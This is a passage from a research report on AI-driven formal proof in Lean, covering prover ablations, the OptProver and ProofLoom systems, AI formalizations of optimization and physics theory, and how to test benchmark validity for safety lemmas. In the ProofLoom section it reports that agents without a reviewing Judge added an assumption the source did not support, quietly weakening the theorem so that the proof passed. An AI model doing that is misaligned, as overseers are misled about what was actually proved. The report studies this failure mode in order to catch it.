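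The effect may be so large because the proofs are long. If each line has a 1% chance of containing an error, a 20-line first draft compiles about 82% of the time, but a 300-line draft, the median length for GPT-6 Astra's proofs on AutoformBench, compiles about 5% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, but a lack of feedback should still hurt much more on long proofs with supporting theory than on a short contest inequality.

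Library search matters more than the table suggests. After losing the search engine, Sol could still read files, and its median number of file reads per run rose from about 7 to 55. The experiment therefore shows only that an agent can manage without one convenient way of finding lemmas. FormalML's small provers got no feedback and had no files to read, which may be why some of them gained so much when the prompt included the right lemmas.

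Removing the textbook made almost no difference to the totals. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 of the 341 tasks with the informal proof and 200 without it, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with it and 133 without. However, Opus 5 proved Rouché's theorem, about the zeros of complex functions, only when it could follow the book's outline. It proved a theorem about matrix approximation only without the book, whose approach led it to an argument that lost an essential condition. Arnal and colleagues attribute the small overall difference to the models' existing knowledge of mathematics. That makes the result less reassuring for a new safety certificate, whose proof the model can't have seen in any form.

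How long the model works also matters. Sol's score fell from 201 tasks to 114 when its reasoning effort was set to medium. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 79 tasks before the software first summarized its conversation, and 101 more afterwards. Changing the agent software had a smaller effect. Opus 5 solved 218 tasks in Claude Code and 211 in the standard loop, with Lean feedback in both.

MathAdv offers some support with weaker models. Yuan and colleagues returned Lean's error messages to two models for up to three rounds while keeping the total number of attempts fixed, and both models improved. The feedback mostly helped them fix syntax and similar local errors, after which the proofs tended to fail because an argument was missing or mistaken. GPT-5.4 in the coding agent Codex proved 21 problems that it had failed to prove alone, but only seven of Codex's proofs chained three or more intermediate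 results. The models on AutoformBench build much longer chains, so this limit probably comes more from the model and the setup than from feedback.

### Why textbook proofs made a prover worse

If a prover does badly on unfamiliar material, one obvious remedy to try is training it on that material. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) did this in *OptProver* with BFS-Prover-V2-7B, an olympiad prover that proposes one tactic at a time and searches through the resulting goals. Their test, OptBench, has 400 lemmas from Optlib, the optimization library that also supplied many of FormalML's problems. The lemmas cover gradients and other basics, convex functions, and steps in proofs that algorithms converge.

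The team used language models to formalize two textbooks, one on convex analysis and one on real analysis. This gave them about 40,000 examples, each pairing a proof state with the next tactic. When they trained BFS-Prover on these examples in the ordinary way, its OptBench score fell.

The textbook proofs were less predictable to the prover than its own proofs. Its average perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing between at each token, was 3.2 for the convex analysis proofs, 2.9 for real analysis and 2.6 for proofs it had found itself. The convex analysis examples hurt performance the most, but the real analysis examples hurt it too, and discarding the examples with high perplexity helped only slightly.

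They attribute this to the prover learning to imitate the textbook style without learning when it works. It began to favour tactics common in the textbooks. Lean accepted these tactics, but they often brought the proof no closer to completion. Such tactics quickly enlarge a tree search. If a proof takes ten steps and every state has one useful tactic, adding one useless but valid tactic at each state raises the number of ten-step paths from 1 to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

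They then used expert iteration to have the prover produce most of its own training data. In this method, the prover searches for proofs of many known theorems, trains on the proofs that Lean accepts, and then searches again. The theorems came from Mathlib and from about 7,000 translated problems in analysis and linear algebra. The textbook proofs stayed in the training data, but the prover's own proofs far outnumbered them. Because the prover could already find these proofs, training on them taught it new subject matter without pushing it toward a new style.

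| Prover on OptBench | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Not reported | 14.25% | 18.75% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Not reported | 12.50% | 19.75% |
| BFS-Prover-V2-7B | 13.25% | 32.00% | Not reported |
| BFS-Prover after expert iteration | 28.75% | 50.00% | Not reported |
| The same, plus preference training | 31.00% | 52.00% | Not reported |
| The same, with a penalty for useless steps | 36.25% | 53.50% | Not reported |
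| OptProver, which also weights tokens | 37.75% | 55.25% | Not reported |

An "attempt" is one complete proof in the rows for DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover, but a whole tree search in the row for BFS-Prover. In their own test of BFS-Prover, Taylor and colleagues let each search expand up to 600 proof states with two proposed tactics at each, or 1,200 proposals. If a tactic averages 20 tokens, that is 24,000 tokens, about three times the longest whole-proof attempt they allowed. So the scores of 14.25% and 32% don't reflect equal effort, and a single BFS-Prover search does about as well as 32 complete proofs from DeepSeek-Prover. But more attempts alone wouldn't close the gap, since DeepSeek-Prover reaches only 18.75% with 256.

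Lean's feedback after every tactic may not explain BFS-Prover's lead. On FormalML, which draws partly on the same library, provers that work one tactic at a time did much worse than the best whole-proof provers. But the tactic-by-tactic provers tested there were other models with smaller search budgets, and the problems were mostly single lines. Comparisons within the BFS-Prover family are more reliable because the type of prover and the test stay the same. In those comparisons, expert iteration gave the largest improvement, 18 points with 32 attempts.

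DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's 14% on OptBench is also far below its 62% on FormalML with the same number of attempts. OptBench uses complete lemmas, whereas FormalML uses lines extracted from proofs, so the drop supports the suspicion that FormalML's extraction method makes many steps easier than they were in the original proof.

### Steps that lead nowhere

The remaining improvements came from teaching the prover to avoid useless steps. Li and colleagues give each step in a search a utility score. A step gets 2 if it is on the path of a completed proof, 1 if Lean accepts it but the search below it uses up its budget without finding a proof, and 0 if Lean rejects it.

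Their example is an inequality related to entropy. For positive numbers uᵢ and vᵢ,

Σ (uᵢ log(uᵢ/vᵢ) − uᵢ + vᵢ) ≥ 0.

Each term uᵢ log(uᵢ/vᵢ) − uᵢ + vᵢ is nonnegative. Since log x ≤ x − 1 for positive x, setting x = vᵢ/uᵢ and multiplying by uᵢ gives uᵢ log(vᵢ/uᵢ) ≤ vᵢ − uᵢ. Negating both sides gives uᵢ log(uᵢ/vᵢ) ≥ uᵢ − vᵢ.

A prover may instead split the sum in two, using Mathlib's rule for sums of additions:

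Σ (uᵢ log(uᵢ/vᵢ) − uᵢ) + Σ vᵢ ≥ 0.

The new inequality is still true, and it's easy to show that Σ vᵢ is positive. But a prover will fail if it then tries to show that the other sum is nonnegative, because that sum is −1 when there is a single term and u₁ = v₁ = 1. The proof has to keep −uᵢ and vᵢ together.

A prover can make the same mistake with the noisy vehicle's certificate, because the squared deviation can rise on average and only its sum with the noise allowance works. Careless splitting can also ruin a proof of a contest inequality, so keeping the right terms together isn't a skill unique to safety lemmas, but the prover has to recognize those terms in a new setting.

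To discourage such steps, the team used preference training. Let π be the model in training and π₀ the model as it was before this stage. For a good step a and a bad step b from the same proof state, training reduces

−log σ(β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(π(b)/π₀(b))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

This rewards the model for raising the probability of a relative to b. The bad steps include ones that Lean accepted but that did not lead to a proof within the budget. Some of them might have done so with more time, so the method teaches the prover to prefer quick proofs, which may not be ideal for lemmas that need long, indirect ones.

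The final version also gives less weight to tokens that had a very low probability under π₀, because these make the ratios unstable. With the best setting, a token with a probability of 50% under π₀ gets about 54% of full weight, and one with a probability of 1% gets about 1%.

With one attempt per problem, the penalty for useless steps raised the score from 31.00% to 36.25%, a difference of 21 problems. With 32 attempts, the difference was six problems, which could be due to chance. This pattern is plausible because the penalty should matter most when the search is short.

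OptProver also kept its contest ability. Its miniF2F score rose slightly with one attempt per problem and didn't change with 32. On ProofNet, the set of undergraduate exercises, it went from 42 solved problems to 49 with 32 attempts per problem. But its proofs can still be roundabout. One, about a step in a common optimization algorithm, runs to more than a hundred lines, many of which negate a statement or reorder the goals.

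### The same result in physics

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysProver*, had the same problem with a different prover and subject. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and collected 2,933 lemmas from the physics library PhysLean. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed ten variations on each lemma. Most didn't compile, and existing provers proved only some of the rest, which left 2,608 variations. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on the original lemmas and these variations.

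They tested several training methods on 250 other lemmas from the same library, with 16 attempts at each:

| Training | Physics lemmas solved |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original prover | 34.0% |
| Imitating proofs by people and other provers | 27.6% |
| Imitating the prover's own successful proofs | 35.6% |
| Reinforcement learning (PhysProver) | 36.4% |

PhysProver's gain is six lemmas, which is too few to show much. The eight-point difference between training it to imitate other proofs and training it to imitate its own is more convincing, and it agrees with what Li and colleagues found in optimization. FormalML also reports large gains from training provers on their own successful proofs. However, a prover's own proofs cover only the lemmas it can already prove, so the two imitation runs differed in the difficulty of the lemmas as well as the style of the proofs.

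PhysProver also solved three more miniF2F problems than the original prover, so physics training did not visibly harm its performance there. One example suggests that it learned to use the lemmas it was given. When proving a lemma from quantum field theory, the original prover cited two lemmas that don't exist, while PhysProver used a suitable one from the prompt. Many of the test lemmas concern algebra in particle physics and relativity, so the results are better evidence about adapting to a specialized library than about reasoning about how systems change over time.

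### How much each factor accounts for

Nobody has varied definitions, feedback and training in the same experiment, so the effects can't be added up or turned into shares of a single gap. But each design gives a rough size for one factor:

| Factor | System and test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New definitions, with few lemmas about them | Small provers on TaoBench | 26 points lost |
| The same | General models without feedback on TaoBench | 17 points lost |
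| Lean feedback | GPT-5.6 Sol on the AutoformBench panel | About 55 points lost without it |
| Training on its own proofs | BFS-Prover on OptBench, 32 attempts | 18 points gained |
| Imitating its own proofs instead of mostly others' | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on physics lemmas | 8 points gained |

Vocabulary alone probably accounts for at most 26 points of the loss in small provers, since the experiment also removed useful lemmas. The loss was close to zero in the calculus chapters. Proof style clearly matters during training, but the 18-point gain from expert iteration also includes whatever BFS-Prover learned about optimization itself. A developer who wants a small prover for safety lemmas should supply the project's lemmas along with its definitions, and train the prover mostly on proofs it has found itself.

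Feedback has the largest effect on frontier agents, but contest proofs may also depend on it. An experiment would have to remove feedback on both contest problems and applied theorems to measure how much of the difference between them it explains. The argument from proof length suggests that results on the applied theorems would worsen more.

New definitions seem to be a much smaller obstacle for an agent that gets feedback. Astra solved 82% of AutoformBench, and the theorems it proved typically depend on about five definitions or lemmas from the task's own files. On TaoBench, the models lost more than 40 points on exercises with five to nine local definitions. The two tests differ in many ways, including the age of the models, but an agent that misuses a definition gets an error message and can try again, a chance that a small prover writing a whole proof doesn't get.

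## Whole theories of stochastic and physical systems formalized with AI

In most experiments so far, the prover received a finished formal statement. A safety project must also formalize the system the statement is about and any theory the proof needs. Since late 2025, several groups have used AI to formalize whole theories, some of which are closely related to safety lemmas.

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, is gradient descent with a noisy estimate of the gradient. The gradient of x²/2 is x itself, so a step of size 0.1 gives

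x(t + 1) = x(t) − 0.1(x(t) + noise) = 0.9x(t) − 0.1 × noise.

That is the noisy vehicle's equation, with w(t) = −0.1 × noise. Theorems about such algorithms usually bound an average distance or gradient, not the probability of reaching a limit, but their proofs also track an expected value from step to step.

### Open obligations decide what to build

Wang and colleagues built ProofLoom, the AI system that encountered the gap between fixed and random states, to formalize stochastic optimization algorithms. It starts with a published algorithm, its main theorem and proof, and must write everything else in Lean.

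One could build the theory from the bottom up, but then a mistake in the definitions may come to light only when the proof reaches a step that they can't support. ProofLoom works from the top down:

1. One agent defines the algorithm in Lean, including its updates, randomness and assumptions, and states the target theorem without proving it.
2. A planner compares the open proof obligations with the published proof and picks the next lemma. A prover writes it, reusing results from Mathlib or from ProofLoom's own library, SOptLib, where it can.
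3. An auditor checks that the new lemma corresponds to a step in the published argument and that the target proof really needs it.
4. If the definitions leave out something that an obligation needs, another agent revises them, and a separate agent called the Judge reviews the change.
5. When no obligations remain, the system generalizes the reusable lemmas and adds them to SOptLib for later algorithms.

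For example, the step from each fixed state to the random state can be proved only if the definitions specify how each state depends on earlier samples. Definitions that omit this still compile in Lean, so the omission shows up only at that step of the proof.

A similar problem arose with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method for neural networks. The first definitions allowed any choice of which sets of parameters count as measurable, so an existing formula about Gaussian distributions didn't apply. In the source, the parameters are vectors of real numbers, so the agents could require the standard choice. They then proved that changing coordinates preserves the quantity in the formula.

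The collection that Wang and colleagues described in September 2026 covers 33 algorithms: 22 from a textbook by Guanghui Lan, eight from research papers and three from research notes. The agents wrote 490,693 lines of Lean for them, about 15,000 per algorithm, with no `sorry`. SOptLib adds 109,634 lines.

Wang and colleagues compared ProofLoom with six other systems on 15 of the algorithms. All seven ran GPT-5.5 for up to 48 hours per algorithm, and people stepped in only to fix infrastructure bugs. Reviewers who didn't know which system had written the code rated it from 1 to 7. A 6 means the algorithm and theorem are faithful to the source and the core of the proof is complete, and a 3 means a core part is missing.

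ProofLoom averaged 6.3 on the textbook algorithms and 6.4 on the algorithms from research papers. The best other system averaged 4.9 and 5.0, and GPT-5.5 in its ordinary coding software averaged 2.8 on both. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the loop and the library. Wang and colleagues developed their prompts on some of the textbook algorithms, but this is unlikely to explain much, because the ratings were equally good on the algorithms from research papers.

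### Repairs that change the claim

An agent can often make an unprovable lemma provable by assuming more. If it is stuck on a lemma about a braking lorry, it could add the hypothesis that the road is dry. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would no longer cover wet roads.

To prevent this, each revision of ProofLoom's definitions comes with a record of what changed and which passage of the source supports the change. The Judge reads the passage to check whether the source assumes the fact or derives it. An assumed fact may become a hypothesis, but a derived one stays on the list of things to prove.

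One case concerned RAPP, an algorithm that stores a point xᵢ and a gradient yᵢ for each part i of a function and refreshes one pair at every step. The published proof requires yᵢ to be the gradient at xᵢ for every i at all times. This follows by induction if the initial pairs are correct, because the refreshed pair is correct by construction and the others don't change. But the Lean definitions allowed any initial gradients.

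The full system added the missing condition on the initial pairs and completed the induction. When Wang and colleagues removed the Judge and ran the same case, the agents also assumed that every earlier subproblem in the run met certain conditions. The agents didn't derive this assumption from the source's assumptions, so their theorem covered fewer runs than the published one.

Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the system on 43 such obstructions, taken from their own records:

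| Version | Right diagnosis, faithful repair | Unresolved | Incorrect repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33 | 9 | 1 |
| Without the Judge | 29 | 8 | 6 |
| Without the planner and auditor | 29 | 13 | 1 |

The increase from one incorrect repair to six is suggestive but not conclusive. Even if the full system avoided five of the errors and introduced none, a five-to-zero split would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The pattern still makes sense, because the agents got stuck more often without a planner and changed the question more often without a Judge.

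The Judge is also a language model, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated errors could gradually make a theorem diverge from its source. Ospanov and colleagues found that a model wrongly approved many translations of contest problems, which are far shorter than these developments.

A file without gaps can also prove a weaker result than the one in its source. For the textbook algorithm SAPD, the published method queries the gradient at one point, but the published proof measures the noise at another. ProofLoom identified the mismatch, but the version that the reviewers rated proves its bounds only under extra premises, and it names one condition on the noise without giving a usable definition. So the 490,693 lines do not prove all 33 published theorems exactly as printed.

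### Mistakes in published proofs

Sometimes the printed theorem or proof is wrong. The formalizations exposed 28 discrepancies in the sources, affecting 22 of the 33 developments. Fifteen are in Lan's textbook. Authors had corrected three of the others in later versions of their papers.

One of the simplest examples is PAGE, an optimization method from 2021. Its theorem allows any step size up to a maximum, but the number of steps it gives is right only for the maximum. Suppose we minimize x²/2 from x = 1 with a step size of 0.001. According to the theorem, 100 steps will bring the expected gradient down to 0.1. But each step multiplies x by 0.999, so after 100 steps x, which is also the gradient, is still above 0.9.

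Another error in the textbook is easy to make in safety work. A method produces several candidate solutions, estimates the gradient at each from random data, and picks the candidate with the smallest estimate. If the estimation error has variance σ², the squared error for any fixed candidate exceeds λσ² with probability at most 1/λ. The textbook wrongly applies this bound to the candidate that the method picked, which is not fixed because it depends on the random estimates.

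Suppose two candidates each have a true gradient of 1, and each estimate is independently off by −1 with probability 1/4 or by +1/3 with probability 3/4. The error has mean 0 and variance 1/3. For λ = 5/2, the bound on the probability of a squared error above 5/6 is 40%. But if either estimate is off by −1, it equals 0 and the method picks that candidate. This happens with probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, or about 44%.

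The final guarantee still holds, because one can bound the largest error among all the candidates, which in this case gives a slightly better result than the printed one. But an engineer who trains ten controllers and keeps the one with the best test results could make the same mistake.

A third discrepancy affects MARS, a method for training large models. The algorithm shortens any correction longer than 1 to length 1, but the proof uses the original correction. If the momentum is 0, the correction is 2 and the two are weighted equally, the new momentum is 1/2 in the algorithm but 1 in the proof. With an equivalent error, a safety proof would cover a different controller from the one in the car.

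Most of the 28 discrepancies are gaps or wrong constants and don't refute the main theorem. Even so, they are a good reason to machine-check the theorems behind safety certificates, many of which have only paper proofs.

### Learning theory and the human share

Statistical learning theory extends bounds on the largest error to infinitely many candidates, such as all neural networks of a given size. A safety project needs these bounds if it learns part of its world model from data, because training selects the model that happens to fit the data best.

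FoML, the Lean library that supplied some of FormalML's problems, contains bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a family can match random plus and minus signs. If some function can match almost any pattern of signs, a good fit to the data is weak evidence that the model is right. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) points out that FoML controls the error over the whole family, which gives loose bounds. It formalizes a sharper theory that considers only functions close to the best one.

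One of its main results is about a function f of n independent, standard normal variables. If f is L-Lipschitz, then

P(f(X) − E[f(X)] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2L²)),

however large n is. The usual proof works with smooth functions, and one then has to extend the result to functions with corners. To do this, one replaces f by its average over a small neighbourhood of each point. A point at distance εr has a value of f that differs by at most Lεr, so the average differs from f by at most a constant times Lε, which goes to 0 with ε. Textbooks often skip this kind of argument. In Lean, it took a substantial amount of work on approximation.

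The project has about 30,000 lines and took about 500 supervised hours. People studied what Mathlib offered, designed the proof strategies and divided the theorems into manageable lemmas. Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent, wrote the formal proofs. One lemma is that redrawing a single variable from its own distribution leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The project uses this trivial-sounding lemma more than 20 times.

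People did much more of the work in the reinforcement learning project from November 2025. Zhang formalized proofs that two classic algorithms, Q-learning and linear temporal difference learning, converge with probability 1. Both learn to predict future rewards from a single long run through a finite set of states. Successive states depend on each other, which makes the noise harder to handle than the noise in the vehicle example.

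The proofs rest on the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, which is close to the theory of supermartingale certificates. Suppose that V(t) is never negative and that

E[V(t + 1) given the past] ≤ (1 + a(t))V(t) + b(t) − c(t),

where a, b and c are nonnegative and known at step t, and the sums of a and b over all steps are finite. Then V(t) converges and the sum of c is finite, with probability 1. If a and b are zero, V is an ordinary supermartingale. The theorem therefore tolerates small increases as long as they die out quickly enough.

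Most published proofs for these algorithms use differential equations, but that route wasn't easy in Mathlib, so Zhang chose the other one. Zhang did most of the work, and used Gemini and ChatGPT to learn Lean, find lemmas in Mathlib and prove some small results. The project took three months of part-time work. Zhang judged that no AI could have done it with little human help, mainly because models couldn't reliably formalize statements or design an extensible framework. Ten months later, ProofLoom was doing both, although it started from detailed published proofs.

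### Heat, diffusion and plasma

For physical models, one of the most substantial formalizations is of De Giorgi–Nash–Moser theory. Let u(x) be the temperature at a point x in a solid and a(x) the conductivity there. If the temperature has settled down, then

−∇·(a∇u) = 0,

which means that no heat builds up anywhere. The conductivity may jump from point to point, as in a mixture of materials, provided that it stays between two positive bounds. The theory proves that the temperature is nevertheless continuous.

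The same equation also governs the probability that a particle diffusing at random through such a material reaches an unsafe region before a safe one, as a function of its starting point. Harnack's inequality, one of the theorems, therefore limits how much riskier one starting point can be than another nearby.

Armstrong and Kempe (2026), in *Formalization of De Giorgi-Nash-Moser Theory in Lean*, describe what this took. One step of the proof defines a sequence Y₀, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, where Yₙ measures how far u rises above a level kₙ inside a ball. The balls shrink and the levels rise, and the equation gives

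Yₙ₊₁ ≤ C · Bⁿ · Yₙ¹⁺ᵅ,

for some constants C > 0, B > 1 and α > 0. If Y₀ is small enough, the sequence goes to 0, so u stays bounded in the smallest ball. To see this, choose r so that B · rᵅ = 1, and suppose that Yₙ ≤ Y₀rⁿ. The right side is then at most (C · Y₀ᵅ) · Y₀rⁿ. If C · Y₀ᵅ ≤ r, this is at most Y₀rⁿ⁺¹, and the induction continues.

That would make a reasonable contest problem. Most of the difficulty was in deriving the inequality. The textbook proof inserts the part of u above the level kₙ, times a cutoff function, into the equation. But u may not have ordinary derivatives, so in Lean one must first prove that this part has a derivative in a weaker sense and that the equation permits inserting the product. Armstrong and Kempe needed roughly 20,000 lines for this kind of background before they could start on the main theory.

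They also had trouble with Mathlib, which treats two functions as the same object if they differ only on a set of measure zero. Switching between these objects and ordinary functions sometimes exceeded Lean's computing limits, so they built a small set of tools that works with ordinary functions directly.

Armstrong and Kempe had language models do much of the work under close supervision. They supplied detailed plans and intervened when the work stalled or needed reorganizing. In 2025, the mathematician Moritz Doll had written that it was "currently not possible" to formalize nontrivial results about solutions of such equations. Armstrong and Kempe published their formalization in April 2026 and credit language models with the change.

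Their theorems also give explicit formulas for the constants. This matters for safety work because an engineer can't use a bound with an unspecified constant to certify anything.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research*, a repository of proofs by teams of mathematicians and AI agents, includes a theorem about another physical system, a plasma whose charged particles collide and move in the electromagnetic field they create. In a box with periodic boundaries, every smooth, positive steady state of this plasma is thermal equilibrium, in which particle velocities have the same normal distribution everywhere. The Lean proof has 10,445 lines.

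These theorems are about systems that have settled down, while a safety lemma is usually about how a system behaves before it settles. But the theorems do add some of the theory of physical systems that Mathlib lacked.

### Fluids and quantum fields

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents, running an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

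People chose the problem and steered the search. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, told the agents about an earlier success with a simpler equation, and used a coding agent to pass useful ideas between groups. OpenAI can't rule out that de-identified data from two mathematicians working on similar problems helped improve its models.

Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that those mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, have since used AI heavily to prove that the speed can become infinite even without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and that proof has a Lean version.

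In a sense, these are safety results with a negative answer. If the specification is that the fluid's speed stays finite, the proofs show that the model violates it for some smooth starting conditions or forces. One example is enough to prove this, although finding it was extremely hard, while a safety lemma has to cover every permitted starting state and disturbance.

The results also have little practical use. Tao (2026) wrote, a few days before OpenAI's announcement, that an answer either way would not radically change how people model the weather or climate, because engineers already know well what fluid simulations can and can't do. Real fluids don't reach infinite speed, so the breakdown is in the model, which is an example of the familiar problem of whether a world model fits the world.

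OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists is a more useful example of statement faithfulness. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI gave the Lean proof to a committee of five experts. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the proof's definitions matched the standard ones.

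By 25 November they had finished. Douglas and colleagues said that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it builds on.

A computer could check the proof, but only experts could judge whether it proved the right statement. Few safety projects can assemble a committee of such experts for each new mathematical model of a lorry, and there won't be decades of literature to check the model's definitions against.

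### Favourable targets and the cost of a theory

Here is how people and AI divided the work in five of these projects:

| Project | People's part | AI's part | Size and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and temporal differences, November 2025 | Design, statements, most proofs | Teaching Lean, finding lemmas, proving small ones | Three months, part-time |
| AI4SLT, 2026 | Strategies and lists of lemmas | Formal proofs | About 30,000 lines, 500 supervised hours |
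| De Giorgi–Nash–Moser, April 2026 | Detailed plans, help when work stalled | Extensive work on the Lean code | 20,000 lines for the background library alone |
| ProofLoom, September 2026 | Choice of sources, infrastructure repairs | Definitions, statements, theory and proofs | 490,693 lines, up to 48 hours per tested algorithm |
| Navier–Stokes with a force, September 2026 | Choice of problem, steering | A new proof and its Lean version | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean |

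The AI companies' formalizations of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups are even more impressive for their length. In many of their failures on CAM-Bench in May, the agents lost control of a long proof. The formalization of the classification is good evidence that this isn't a permanent limit, at least for a company that devotes enough resources to one project. Both theorems belong to pure mathematics, so their formalizations are weak evidence about what AI can prove about probability or physical systems.

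A list of finished projects leaves out failed attempts, so it can't give a success rate. OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, then moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked the most promising. About 130 billion of the roughly 300 billion tokens that the agents wrote went to Navier–Stokes. A safety engineer who needs a proof about one lorry can't switch to another because its equations look easier. ProofLoom's tests on 15 algorithms come closer to giving a success rate, but all 15 have published proofs for the agents to follow.

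The resources required also vary enormously. OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and the model that found it was not publicly available. ProofLoom ran on GPT-5.5, a much more ordinary model. On each of the four algorithms for which Wang and colleagues measured token use, ProofLoom processed between 129 and 365 million tokens, most of them text it had already read and stored. That is still at least 60 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 used for a typical CAM-Bench exercise.

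Wang and colleagues also formalized those four algorithms without SOptLib. The human ratings didn't change, but total token use rose from about 830 million to 1.6 billion. The increase ranged from 8% for one algorithm to more than 100% for another. So for these algorithms, the agents needed more tokens without the supporting theory but still finished the work.

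## Measurements that would settle the question

Wang and colleagues changed only the supporting theory when they ran ProofLoom with and without SOptLib, but four algorithms are too few to settle the question. In most of the other evidence, the provers, subjects and libraries all differ. A better test would start with two falsifiable claims. The first is that provers with higher competition scores also prove more safety lemmas. The second is that competition scores still help predict success on safety lemmas after controlling for general ability at formal proof.

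### Whether the rankings agree

To test the first claim, one can rank the provers by competition score and again by the share of safety lemmas they prove, then compute the rank correlation. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if they are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For n provers without ties, it equals 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences between each prover's two positions.

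The correlation is very unstable with few provers. Four small provers have scores on both FormalML and Poiroux and colleagues' test on research projects. If we use DeepSeek-Prover-V2's FormalML score without long reasoning, the two rankings differ only in the order of the last two provers, so D is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. If we use its score with long reasoning, it drops from first to last on FormalML, D rises to 14, and the correlation falls to −0.4.

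A comparison of nine or ten models, about as many as AutoformBench had, is still a weak test. If ten models give a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the true relationship could be very strong or absent. If forty models gave the same correlation, the interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.77.

Pooling small provers and frontier agents to reach forty systems can create a correlation by itself. Suppose five agents beat five small provers on both tests, and the two rankings are unrelated within each group. The rank correlation across all ten is still about 0.76. That correlation wouldn't help a safety team choose between two agents, so the two groups need separate analyses.

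PutnamBench can no longer rank the best agents, so one could count the problems each agent solves for less than a dollar, or use only new contests.

The choice of safety lemmas also matters. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a benchmark about predicting what happens when a company changes, is a good example for this kind of study because it compared its ranking of 12 models with a ranking based on real changes, using criteria set in advance. The correlation was 0.92, but it fell to 0.73 without two of the changes, both at US banks. One or two unusual certificate projects could affect a test of provers just as much.

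### Holding general ability fixed

The second claim is about incremental prediction, meaning whether one measurement improves a forecast that already uses another. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths rise together because both rise in hot weather. Once we know the temperature, ice cream sales don't help predict deaths. Competition scores and safety lemma scores could likewise rise together because both depend on general formal ability, in which case competition scores wouldn't help predict safety lemma scores once we had measured that ability.

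Let r be the correlation between competition and safety scores, and let a and b be their correlations with general ability. With general ability held fixed, the correlation becomes

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If r is 0.7 and both a and b are 0.85, this is about −0.08, so the competition score adds nothing.

That calculation assumes that we can measure general ability precisely. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which ice cream sales and drownings were related only through heat. When they controlled for people's rough ratings of the heat instead of the recorded temperature, ice cream sales seemed to predict drownings in 92% of simulations. This error is more common in larger samples, because the part of the heat's effect that the ratings miss is easier to detect.

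The same thing would happen with provers. If noise in our test of general ability lowers a and b from 0.85 to 0.68, the formula gives 0.44 instead of −0.08, and the competition score appears useful when it isn't. The general test therefore has to be long and varied, with theorems from neither contests nor safety work. Westfall and Yarkoni also recommend statistical models that account for measurement error.

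*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) had the opposite problem, too little data. It tested whether commonsense benchmarks predict performance on eight other tasks that need common sense. Across 23 language models, some correlations were strong, one as high as 0.88. None remained statistically significant after the study controlled for model size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks, and corrected for the number of comparisons. Gevers and Daelemans note that 23 models give such an analysis limited power. With ten models and one control, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.87.

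They also found that repaired versions of the benchmarks didn't predict the other tasks any better than the originals. Correcting the faults in miniF2F is worth doing, but it may not make scores on it a better predictor of whether AI can prove safety lemmas.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used more data, from 96 model configurations each scored on twelve benchmarks. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of paid professional work or tool use from the other eleven. A simple average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors' advantage was statistically clear with linear methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees. If provers are similar, most of a competition score's predictive power will come from general ability, and anything it adds beyond that will be small and hard to detect.

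Zhu also found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Newer models do better on nearly everything, so a panel of models released over two years would show a strong correlation between almost any two tests. Comparing agents released within a few months of each other avoids most of this effect.

Format may also cause false agreement. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Benchmarks of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as benchmarks of the same capability, and a shared format sometimes mattered more than a shared subject. So the contest problems and the safety lemmas should come in the same kind of Lean project, with the same tools and budget.

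Checks like these are still uncommon. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks. According to Zhu, the reviewers found that only about half of the benchmarks came with any evidence that they measure what they are supposed to measure, and 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

### Obligations in matched pairs

The safety lemmas should come from real certificate projects and include the routine linking lemmas. Published certificates may be in a model's training data, so the test's builders should use unpublished ones or change the dynamics and constants of published ones, and keep the test set private.

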